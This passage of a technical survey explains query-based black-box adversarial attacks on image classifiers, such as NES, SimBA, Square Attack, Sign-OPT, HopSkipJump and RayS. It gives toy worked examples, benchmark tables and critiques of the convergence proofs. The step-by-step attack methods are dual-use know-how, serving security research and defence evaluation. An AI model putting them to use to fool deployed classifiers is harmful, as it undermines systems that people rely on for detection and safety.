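AutoZOOM needed over 99% fewer queries than ZOO, even though all four attacks searched spaces of the same size. The main difference is that ZOO measures slopes entry by entry, while AutoZOOM uses random directions. AutoZOOM still depends on the small space, because without it the attack didn't succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, reducing the space saved only 35–40% of queries. AutoZOOM's first successful perturbations on ImageNet were about three times as large as ZOO's.

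### Remembering earlier estimates

NES makes a new estimate at every step, although successive gradients have a cosine of about 0.9. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry instead keep a running guess v of the gradient and improve it with two queries per step. They call this a bandit method, after problems in which a player learns only the payoff of the action just taken. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u.
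2. Query the model at two inputs, one a short way from the current image in the direction v + δu and the other in the direction v − δu.
3. Use the difference between the two losses to adjust v along u.
4. Move the image one step using v, and keep v for the next round.

Suppose the attacker's guess for the two-pixel classifier is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the true gradient (3, 4). Let u be (0, 1) and δ be 0.5. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) by 0.01 times (1, 0.5) gives a margin of 1.05, and moving by 0.01 times (1, −0.5) gives 1.01. The two inputs differ by 0.01 in the second pixel, so the margin's slope along that pixel is 4. Adding 0.2 times this slope to the guess's second component gives (1, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.97. A pair of NES queries with the same u would give (0, 4), with a cosine of 0.8, because NES doesn't reuse the earlier guess about the first pixel.

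The full version also gives v a single value per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of about 36. The team ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | L-infinity: average queries | L-infinity: failures | L2: average queries | L2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
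| Bandit, memory only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, memory and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

The averages include only successful attacks, so an attack that also succeeds on hard images can look less efficient than it is. The full bandit method averaged 1,117 queries across all its successes in L-infinity, but only 703 on the images where NES also succeeded. On VGG16, another image network, however, it failed more often than NES in L2 (17.2% of images against 11.6%), with settings that the team had tuned only on Inception-v3.

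### Starting from a surrogate's gradient

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute its exact gradient and use that as a first guess at the target's. Cheng and colleagues do this in P-RGF, short for "prior-guided random gradient-free". They draw each direction as

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r,

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1 and r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. With λ = 1, the attacker relies on the surrogate alone.

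The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker can estimate α without knowing the target's gradient g, because α is the slope of the target's loss along v divided by the length of g. One extra query gives the slope. To estimate the length, the attacker measures slopes in a few random directions of length 1. The squares of these slopes average ‖g‖²/d, so multiplying their average by d gives an estimate of ‖g‖². Cheng and colleagues use ten directions and repeat the measurement every ten steps.

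Their formula sets λ to 1 when α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). For 50 directions on Inception-v3, the cosine must be at least about 0.019. A surrogate's gradient can therefore be about 89 degrees away from the target's and still be more useful than an estimate from 50 random directions, which has a cosine of about 0.014. On MNIST, where images have 784 entries, the surrogate would need a cosine of about 0.34.

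This may explain an apparent conflict with *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, in which Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) found that surrogate and target gradients were almost at right angles on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cited the same finding for ImageNet, and concluded that simply combining the two gradients wouldn't work. A surrogate gradient almost at right angles to the target's can still be close enough to help on ImageNet, but not on MNIST. They had more success starting from examples that fooled a surrogate but not the target. Starting there instead of from the original images reduced the average number of queries by over 75% on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

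Cheng and colleagues compared most of these methods in one experiment, with untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, a limit of 10,000 queries, and an L2 budget of about 16 on Inception-v3. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 2,443 (85.4%) | 2,065 (94.8%) |
| NES | 1,718 (95.5%) | 969 (98.4%) |
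| Random directions | 1,309 (97.7%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| Random directions with tiles | 910 (99.1%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| Bandit, memory and tiles | 874 (97.2%) | 512 (96.8%) |
| P-RGF | 745 (98.1%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF with tiles | 649 (99.1%) | 232 (99.6%) |

The surrogate was ResNet-152, a larger model from the same family as ResNet-50. Compared with plain random directions, it reduced queries by 61% on ResNet-50 but only 43% on Inception-v3, so the reduction probably depends on how similar the surrogate and target are. The surrogate is most useful early in an attack, because its gradient agrees less with the target's as the image changes.

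### Keeping whatever helps

Random search doesn't need a gradient estimate at all. The attacker repeats a simple loop:

1. Propose a change to the current image.
2. Query the model on the changed image and compute the loss.
3. Keep the change if the loss has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
4. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

*Random Logit Scaling* describes random search and gradient estimation in terms of the same quantity, L(x + μu) − L(x). Gradient estimation uses the size of this difference, while random search uses only its sign. Random search therefore discards information, but each successful query also updates the image, whereas a query for gradient estimation only measures a slope. Random search can also propose large changes, because it doesn't assume that the loss is roughly linear between the two inputs.

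*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which changes an image along a fixed set of directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. SimBA picks an unused direction at random and adds ε times that direction to the image. If the probability of the original class falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average.

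Because the directions are at right angles to each other and SimBA never repeats one, the squared lengths of its steps add up. After T accepted steps, the perturbation's L2 size is ε√T. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, 100 accepted steps give a perturbation of size 2. Halving ε allows four times as many accepted steps for the same size.

On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.2, SimBA might first try raising the first pixel to 0.7, which raises the margin to 1.6. It then tries lowering the pixel to 0.3, which reduces the margin to 0.4, so it keeps that change. Lowering the second pixel to 0.3 brings the margin to −0.4 and changes the label. The total perturbation has an L2 size of 0.28. A size of 0.2 would have been enough, but SimBA takes the same size step in every direction, however steep the slope.

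The directions can be single pixels or cosine waves from the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT represents an image as a sum of slow and fast waves. Guo and colleagues' DCT version starts with the slowest eighth of the waves and adds more if these run out. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a slow wave lowered the original class's probability in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for single pixels. The median query counts on 1,000 ImageNet images were as follows.

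| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, single pixels | 944 | 7,038 |
| SimBA, cosine waves | 582 | 4,854 |

These figures can't be compared directly with Cheng and colleagues' averages, because a few hard images can raise an average far above the median. The slow waves have the same drawback as ZOO's small space. In targeted attacks, the cosine version failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version always succeeded.

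Better fixed directions may be hard to find. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried directions derived from the main patterns in models' gradients. These directions clearly beat single pixels but were no better than cosine waves with a well-chosen number of frequencies.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, propose changes to square patches of the image instead. In L-infinity, the attack works roughly as follows:

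1. Start with a perturbation that already uses the whole budget.
2. Choose the side of the square from a schedule that shrinks it as the attack goes on, and place the square at random.
3. Inside the square, set each colour channel to its original value plus or minus ε.
4. Query the model, and keep the change if the loss has improved.

For a linear model, the best L-infinity perturbation moves every pixel by the full budget, so only the sign of each change has to be found. Square Attack searches over these signs. On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.15, it might start at (0.65, 0.35), where the margin is 0.85. If it then tries 0.35 for the first pixel, the margin drops to −0.05 and the attack succeeds on its second query. With hundreds of thousands of entries, trying signs one at a time would be far too slow, so the attack changes a square of neighbouring entries together. *Evaluation of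 Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains the square shape by the filters in convolutional networks, which each cover a small patch of the image.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, which had been the best L-infinity attack. *Random Logit Scaling* says Square Attack needs "only a few dozen queries", but this can't be true when the perturbation budget is small. In a 2025 comparison on ResNet-50, described below, Square Attack succeeded on 26.5% of images within 1,000 queries when the L2 budget was 1, and on 75.2% when it was 4.

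### Does a score-level attack have to estimate a gradient?

SimBA and Square Attack have the same access to the model as ZOO and NES, but they never construct a gradient. They therefore don't fit Garcia and colleagues' description of score-level attackers as estimating a derivative, or Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry's view that gradient estimation is the central problem for black-box attacks that save queries.

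SimBA could be described as estimating the gradient crudely, since with a very small ε each query would reveal the sign of one slope. That description doesn't fit Square Attack, which can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, because the slope at the current image may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

Researchers also disagree about which attacks estimate gradients. SignHunter searches only for the sign of each gradient component. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* lists it as a gradient attack, whereas *Random Logit Scaling* says SignHunter eliminates gradient estimation. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* also lists NAttack as gradient-free, although NAttack's objective, the average loss over a distribution of inputs, has the same form as the one NES differentiates.

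The score-level setting is simpler to define by what the attacker sees, with gradient estimation as one way of using the scores. Under this definition, the proof that NES is close to optimal doesn't limit how few queries a score-level attack can need, because the proof applies only to estimating an unknown gradient from a given number of slopes.

### Using the shape of the boundary

Newer attacks haven't abandoned gradient estimates. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, estimate gradients mainly at the decision boundary. The K refers to a harder goal that the attack also supports, which is to replace all of the model's top K predictions. For an ordinary untargeted attack, K is 1 and the attack works as follows:

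1. Estimate the gradient from 30 random low-frequency changes, step in that direction, and repeat until the label changes.
2. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between the original image and the misclassified one.
3. Estimate the gradient at this boundary point from the scores of nearby inputs.
4. Use the estimate to look for a closer boundary point along a semicircle between the original image and the current boundary point, then return to step 3.

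The margin is zero at the boundary, which removes the problem that made unpaired NES estimates so noisy. The attacker can therefore multiply each random change by the resulting score difference and add up the results, without pairing the queries.

The semicircle comes from an earlier hard-label attack and has a geometric justification. If the boundary is flat, the line from the original image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. By Thales's theorem, that point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to any other boundary point in the same plane. On the two-pixel classifier, the original input is (0.5, 0.5), and the boundary point (0.5, 0.25) is 0.25 away. The circle with these two points as the ends of its diameter crosses the boundary again at (0.38, 0.34), the closest boundary point, which is 0.2 away from the original input.

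Reza and colleagues compared GSBA^K with Square Attack on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images for each goal.

| Goal and L2 budget | Queries | Square Attack | GSBA^K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1 | 1,000 | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| Untargeted, 1 | 10,000 | 58.1% | 76.8% |
| Untargeted, 4 | 1,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Untargeted, 4 | 10,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Targeted, 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| Targeted, 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

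Square Attack and GSBA^K are about equal at 1,000 queries, but GSBA^K is much better at targeted attacks and at finding small perturbations when it has more queries. Square Attack ran with its default settings, so tuning it for such small budgets might narrow the gap. When the goal was to push the original class out of the top four, Square Attack led GSBA^K by 41.3% to 34.2% at 1,000 queries with a perturbation budget of 4.

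An attacker with surrogates may do better still. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query-based attacks and ranked MCG, which uses surrogates, as the strongest score-level attack. It also found that surrogate-assisted attacks, including P-RGF, were more efficient in both queries and perturbation size. The benchmark covers methods published up to 2023, so it doesn't show whether MCG would beat GSBA^K. Square Attack remains a standard test for new defences, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) described it as "very powerful".

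## Attacking with only the predicted label

A hard-label attacker can't estimate a gradient from finite differences. If an attacker raises and lowers each pixel of the two-pixel classifier's original input by 0.0001, as ZOO does, all four queries return A, so both estimated slopes are zero. Very close to the boundary, the two queries for a pixel can return different labels. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the estimated slope is then (1 − 0)/0.0002 = 5,000 for either pixel, so the attacker doesn't learn that the second pixel matters more.

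Computing the Carlini and Wagner loss from the predicted label alone doesn't help, because the loss becomes a step function, as Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. With κ = 0, the loss is 1 wherever the label is unchanged and 0 everywhere else.

The attacker needs a quantity that changes gradually and that they can measure or control using only labels. Examples are the distance between a misclassified image and the original, the share of noisy copies of an image that get a certain label, and the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction.

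### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with a large perturbation that fools the model, then shrinks it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from random noise, drawing every pixel from the full brightness range and redrawing the image until its label differs from the original's. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

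The attacker can compute the distance to the original image without a query, and needs labels only to check that the current image still fools the model. Each round works as follows:

1. Orthogonal step: draw a random perturbation whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance, and adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before.
2. Query the model. If the image no longer fools it, discard the step and draw again.
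3. Inward step: move the image towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance.
4. Query again. Keep the new image if it fools the model, and otherwise go back to the image from before the orthogonal step.

Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier has reached the boundary at (0.5, 0.25), a distance of 0.25 from the original. If the attacker moves 10 degrees clockwise around the original, the image lands at (0.457, 0.254), where the margin is −0.115 and the label is B. The attacker can then move it inward to a distance of 0.224 from the original. A 10-degree move the other way lands at (0.543, 0.254), where the label is A, so the attacker discards it. Repeating this process brings the image towards (0.38, 0.34), the closest boundary point.

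Half of all small orthogonal steps succeed in this example because the boundary is straight. Brendel and colleagues use this to set δ. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are too long to treat the boundary as roughly flat, so the attack shortens them. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how often the inward step succeeds. Inward steps must shrink as the image approaches the closest boundary point, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

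Ten runs of the walk on the same image ended at two different perturbations of similar size. Full convergence on ResNet-50 took about 1.2 million queries, but the image looks like the original much earlier. In one targeted attack that started from a photograph of a Dalmatian, people could clearly recognise the original tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

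Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name of the top result. Most perturbations were larger than those on ImageNet models, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

### Averaging over noise

Ilyas and colleagues replace the missing score with a measure of how robust an image's label is to random noise. They add noise of up to μ to every pixel, query the model on many such copies, and average the rank-based score described earlier, k minus the target class's rank, to get what they call a proxy score. If the model returns only one label, k is 1 and a copy classified as the target scores 0, so an implementation has to give other copies a lower score. The simplest choice is 1 for the target label and 0 for any other, which makes the proxy score the share of noisy copies classified as the target.

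Although each label is all or nothing, this share changes gradually. At the boundary point (0.5, 0.25) of the two-pixel classifier, with B as the target and μ = 0.1, half of the noisy copies get the label B. Lowering the first pixel by 0.01 raises the share to 53.75%, and lowering the second by 0.01 instead raises it to 55%. These increases of 3.75 and 5 percentage points are in the ratio 3 to 4, like the entries of the true gradient.

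At the original input, the margin is 1 and noise of up to 0.1 per pixel lowers it by at most 0.7. Every noisy copy therefore gets the label A, and the proxy score is as flat as the label. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the target class and move it gradually towards the original, as in their attack on models that return only the top k scores.

The proxy score takes many queries to measure. With 100 copies, a share near one half has a random error of about five percentage points, as large as the effect of lowering the second pixel by 0.01. The attack uses NES to estimate the gradient of the proxy score, and each step requires many proxy scores. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

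Using noise once to estimate the score and again to estimate the gradient is wasteful. The NES formula contains no derivative of the loss, so it also works on a step function, and an attacker could apply it directly to the labels. HopSkipJump, described below, does something very similar.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

OPT, the attack of Cheng, Le and colleagues, searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, the boundary distance is

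g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x0 + λθ/‖θ‖ has a different label from x0.

In a targeted attack, the predicted label must be the target class. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest distance g to the boundary, and the adversarial example is the point where that direction meets the boundary.

On the two-pixel classifier, g is 1/3 for lowering only the first pixel and 1/4 for lowering only the second. Its minimum is 0.2, in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), directly opposite the gradient. Raising either pixel leads away from the boundary, so g is infinite in those directions.

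The attacker can measure g by binary search. Lowering the first pixel from 0.5 to its minimum of 0 changes the label to B, so the boundary lies between these values. Each query halves this range.

| First pixel lowered by | Label | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | B | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | A | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | B | 0.3125 to 0.34375 |
| 0.328125 | A | 0.328 to 0.344 |
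| 0.3359375 | B | 0.328 to 0.336 |

After six queries, the attacker knows the distance to within 0.01. On a real network, a line can cross the boundary several times, and binary search may miss the nearest crossing. So when OPT has no earlier estimate, it first moves outward in small, equal steps until the label changes, then starts binary search.

A small change in direction usually changes g only slightly, so the attacker can use g as a loss. This is often true even if the model isn't continuous. Cheng, Le and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and found barely visible adversarial perturbations within 30,000 queries. But g can still jump, for example if a small change in direction makes the line just miss a bulge in the boundary.

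To estimate the gradient of g, OPT uses the random-direction estimator from the score-level setting, with g in place of the loss. It compares g(θ + βu) with g(θ), where β is 0.005, and averages over 20 random vectors u per step. The differences in g are tiny, so the attacker has to measure it very accurately. If θ is (−1, 0) and u is (0, −1), for example, g falls from 0.3333 to 0.3311, a change of 0.0022, which is smaller than the uncertainty left after the six halvings above. OPT starts from the previous value of g and moves up or down in steps of 1% until the boundary lies between two points. In this example, that takes two queries, and eight halvings then reduce the uncertainty to about 0.00001. One slope therefore takes about ten queries.

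OPT found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, its average L2 perturbation was 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000.

### One query per direction

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) saves most of these queries by measuring only whether g rises or falls. The attacker already knows g(θ), so a single query at that distance in the new direction is enough. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer in that direction; otherwise it is farther away.

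On the two-pixel classifier, g is 1/3 in the direction (−1, 0). Moving 1/3 in the direction (−1, −0.1) leads to about (0.168, 0.467), where the label is B, so lowering the second pixel a little brings the boundary closer. Moving the same distance in the direction (−1, 0.1) leads to (0.168, 0.533), where the label is still A.

Sign-OPT queries Q random directions this way. It multiplies each random vector by +1 if the boundary got farther away and −1 if it got closer, adds up the results, and moves θ in the opposite direction to the sum. It needs binary search only to choose the step size and to measure g at the new direction.

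The signs discard the sizes of the slopes, but this loses surprisingly little. For q directions at right angles to one another in d dimensions, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, show that the squared cosine between the estimate from signs and the true gradient of g averages

[2(q − 1)/π + 1]/d.

With exact slopes, the average squared cosine would be q/d. For 200 directions on an Inception-v3 image, the formulas give a cosine of about 0.022 with signs and 0.027 with exact slopes. Signs therefore retain about 80% of the cosine, and using about 1.6 (π/2) times as many directions makes up for the loss. Each direction takes one query instead of about ten, so the attacker needs far fewer queries overall. Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs five to ten times fewer queries than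 OPT.

They also tried SVM-OPT, a more elaborate estimation method that searches for a vector consistent with every measured sign. It performed about as well as adding up the signed vectors.

### Label signs around a boundary point

The Boundary Attack discards every random step that restores the original label, although such a step shows on which side of the boundary that direction lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes. The L2 version of their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, works like this:

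1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one.
2. Query the model at many random points a short distance δ from the boundary point. Multiply each random direction by +1 if the label there is wrong and by −1 if it is the original label, then average the results.
3. Move from the boundary point in the averaged direction, starting with a long step and shortening it until the new image fools the model.
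4. Return to step 1 with the new image.

Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier is at (0.5, 0.25) and tries three directions.

| Direction | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | (−1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | B | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | B | (0.6, −0.8) |

The contributions add up to (−0.4, −1.8), which is 24 degrees from the best direction, (−0.6, −0.8). A step of length 0.1 in the direction of the sum, followed by a binary search towards the original, reduces the distance from 0.25 to 0.239. With the exact gradient, the same step would reduce it to 0.224.

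The estimate works only close to the boundary, because farther away every random point gets the same label and the average is noise. At the boundary point closest to the original image, the line from that image meets the boundary at a right angle. The estimated direction then points away from the image along this line on average, and the binary search returns the attack to the same point.

The L-infinity version of HopSkipJump moves by the sign of its gradient estimate and limits how much each pixel changes. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeded more often and found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack and OPT.

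Whether HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT is better seems to depend on the norm. In L2 attacks on the image network Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues measured average perturbations of 8.79 for Sign-OPT and 11.65 for HopSkipJump after 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump performed far better in the L-infinity experiments of Garcia and colleagues, discussed below.

### Searching without a gradient estimate

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, dispense with gradients and consider only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. Like Square Attack, RayS searches over signs, which suits L-infinity attacks. There are still 2^d such directions, so the search is greedy:

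1. Start with +1 for every entry.
2. Flip the signs of a block of entries.
3. Query the model in the new direction at the smallest boundary distance found so far.
4. If the label is still the original one, discard the flip. Otherwise, find the new, smaller distance by binary search and keep the flip.

The blocks begin with the whole image and become half as large at each stage. Most flips don't help, and rejecting one takes a single query. Sign-OPT uses a similar query to decide how a direction should count in its gradient estimate, whereas RayS simply drops directions that don't help. (In the published pseudocode for the binary search, the two branches appear to be swapped.)

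On the two-pixel classifier, RayS starts with (1, 1), which leads away from the boundary. Flipping the whole image gives (−1, −1), and binary search finds an L-infinity distance of 1/7, the smallest possible. At that distance, flipping either pixel back leaves the label as A, so the attacker rejects both flips with only two more queries.

Starting with large blocks matters even in this small example. A simpler version of RayS flips one entry at a time. From (1, 1), it would try (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither direction reaches the boundary before the pixels reach 0 or 1, so the simpler version would never find an adversarial example.

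### What the proofs cover

Several of these attacks have theorems about them, but none of the theorems guarantees that the attack finds the smallest perturbation. In the table, T is the number of steps, and O(…) means "at most proportional to". A function is smooth here if its gradient can't change faster than some fixed rate.

| Attack | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | g is smooth and measured accurately enough | the average squared length of g's gradient falls to δ² within O(d/δ²) steps |
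| Sign-OPT | g is smooth, its gradient is bounded, and the gradient noise is symmetric with a single peak | the expected length of g's gradient is O(√(d/T) + d/√Q) |
| HopSkipJump, whole path | two classes, exact gradients, a smooth margin with no zero gradient on the boundary | the image approaches a point where small moves along the boundary no longer help |
| HopSkipJump, one estimate | a smooth margin and a starting point exactly on the boundary | the expected estimate approaches the gradient's true direction as δ shrinks |
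| RayS, one entry at a time | enough queries | flipping any single sign wouldn't bring the boundary closer |

When the gradient of g is zero, turning slightly in any direction doesn't help, but the boundary may be much closer in a completely different direction. The result for RayS is even weaker, since the direction (1, 1) in the example above satisfies it but never reaches the boundary.

The Sign-OPT bound has a second term, d/√Q, which doesn't shrink as the attack takes more steps. With Q = 200 directions per step and d = 268,203 dimensions, this term is about 19,000, up to an unknown constant. To make it small, the attacker would need more than d², or about 72 billion, directions per step. The theorem therefore can't explain why Sign-OPT works with a few hundred.

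Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe their HopSkipJump attack as having a convergence analysis, while Garcia and colleagues write that it lacks the kind OPT and Sign-OPT have. The first HopSkipJump theorem proves convergence only for an attacker with exact gradients. The second covers the expected direction of a gradient estimated from labels, but does not bound the random error from a finite number of queries. The error bound in the second theorem grows with δ²d², where δ is the size of the perturbations used to estimate the gradient and d is the input dimension, so δ should shrink in proportion to 1/d as images get larger.

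### Comparing the estimates with true gradients

Garcia and colleagues measured how far each attack's first estimate was from the true input gradient, averaging over 50 CIFAR-10 images. The L2 deviation was 40.7 for Sign-OPT and 69.3 for HopSkipJump. They attribute HopSkipJump's larger deviation to noisier estimates. HopSkipJump uses one label per random direction, while Sign-OPT compares two boundary distances to get a sign.

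These figures are hard to interpret. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so Garcia and colleagues can't have scaled both the gradients and the estimates to length 1. A random vector with 3,072 entries of typical size 1 has a length of about 55. Much of the measured deviation could therefore come from differences in length, which hardly matter to attacks that set the step size separately.

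Sign-OPT also estimates a different gradient, that of the boundary distance g with respect to the direction θ. Lengthening θ doesn't change g, so the gradient of g is always at right angles to θ. On the two-pixel classifier, the gradient of g at θ = (−1, 0) is (0, 0.44), while the input gradient of the margin is (3, 4), so even a perfect estimate of the first would deviate from the second. HopSkipJump estimates the gradient at a boundary point, whereas Garcia and colleagues computed the true gradient at the original image.

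The deviations don't predict which attack succeeds either. The following table gives success rates from the same paper for 100 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The robust model is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Ordinary model, 4,000 queries | Ordinary model, 14,000 queries | Robust model, 4,000 queries | Robust model, 14,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
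| Sign-OPT | 52% | 79% | 2% | 3% |
| Sign-OPT, 16 × 16 | 21% | 36% | 2% | 3% |
| Sign-OPT, autoencoder | 20% | 35% | 8% | 11% |
| HopSkipJump | 88% | 100% | 15% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump, 16 × 16 | 82% | 97% | 25% | 32% |
| RayS | 98% | 100% | 33% | 39% |

The 16 × 16 and autoencoder versions search a smaller space, like ZOO and AutoZOOM. If θ' is a direction in the small space and D(θ') is its enlarged version, the adversarial example is

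x = x0 + g(D(θ')) · D(θ')/‖D(θ')‖.

The 16 × 16 versions search 768 dimensions instead of 3,072 and enlarge the result by bilinear interpolation. The autoencoder version uses a network that Garcia and colleagues trained on the test images.

Interpolation lowered HopSkipJump's deviation from 69.3 to 55.9 but barely changed Sign-OPT's (40.7 to 40.6). The autoencoder raised Sign-OPT's deviation to 49.6, but success on the robust model still improved. On CIFAR-10, interpolation helped only HopSkipJump, and only against the robust model. It was more useful on ImageNet, where the images are larger. After 8,000 queries there, it had increased the success rate by a factor of 1.4 for HopSkipJump and 2.1 for Sign-OPT.

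Garcia and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether smaller search spaces lead to more natural-looking adversarial examples. They compared altered and original images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures differences in the features a neural network detects, so lower values are better. On the robust model after 4,000 queries, interpolation reduced HopSkipJump's distance from 3.57 to 0.68. *Less is More* also describes a version that starts with a small space and enlarges it when the quality of the search declines, much as ZOO does for hard images.

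### Momentum and surrogates

Most later attacks improved the gradient estimate but still moved by ordinary gradient descent. ARS-OPT, introduced by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum. It keeps a second direction m, which accumulates past updates, alongside the current direction θ:

1. Compute a lookahead direction (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the gradient's direction there from q label signs, as Sign-OPT does.
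3. Measure the slope of the boundary distance along the estimated direction by binary search, and multiply the direction by this slope.
4. Subtract a multiple of the result from the lookahead direction to get the new θ, and subtract a larger multiple from m.

The result in step 3 is on average much shorter than the true gradient, because a few signs capture only a small part of it. Xu and colleagues correct this in the update to m by multiplying the result by d/[2(q − 1)/π + 1]. With 200 signs on a 268,203-entry image, the factor is about 2,100.

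PARS-OPT also uses surrogate models. It finds the point where the current direction θ meets a surrogate's boundary and differentiates the surrogate's margin there with respect to θ. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, which can't be differentiated directly because it comes from a binary search. The attack then measures the slope of the target's boundary distance along this gradient and combines it with an estimate from random directions.

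Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows average L2 perturbations after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
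| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, 56 × 56 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Momentum helped a lot on the Swin Transformer, but ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. Searching a space of 56 by 56 pixels helped in every case. Surrogates worked best for untargeted attacks, and the small space for targeted ones. Some of PARS-OPT's lead comes from the surrogates rather than the momentum. Prior-OPT, an earlier attack without momentum, reached 3.12 on Inception-v4 with the same two surrogates. The gap was wider at 2,000 queries, where PARS-OPT reached 9.91 and Prior-OPT reached 13.42.

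Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an idealised version of PARS-OPT shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the boundary distance is smooth and convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The boundary distance isn't convex even on the two-pixel classifier. It is 1/4 at θ = (0, −0.1) and 1/3 at θ = (−1, 0), an average of 0.292, but it is 0.296 at the midpoint, (−0.5, −0.05). More generally, a continuous function that depends only on the direction of θ can't be convex unless it is constant. The theorem may explain why momentum is worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee how fast a real attack converges.

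### Better starting directions

RayS starts with the same direction for every image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that most hard-label attacks neglect the starting direction, and that the usual ones are hard to improve with fewer than about 100 queries. Their attack changes both the starting direction and the search. They first analyse sign-flipping attacks, which they regard as approximating the sign of the true gradient.

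One theorem gives an upper bound on how many random directions, with entries of +1 or −1, an attacker must draw to get, with a chosen probability, at least one whose cosine with the gradient is ζ or more. The bound grows exponentially with dζ². For a CIFAR-10 image, a cosine of 0.1 and a probability of 50%, it is about 15 trillion. This is loose, since about 46 million directions would be enough if the gradient is spread over many entries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the simple version of RayS, but that version keeps every flip that helps instead of drawing directions independently, so it can make progress much faster.

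For RayS with blocks, another theorem guarantees a level of agreement between the final direction and the gradient's sign that depends on how well the attack chooses a block at each stage. If the errors in these choices are large, the theorem guarantees nothing.

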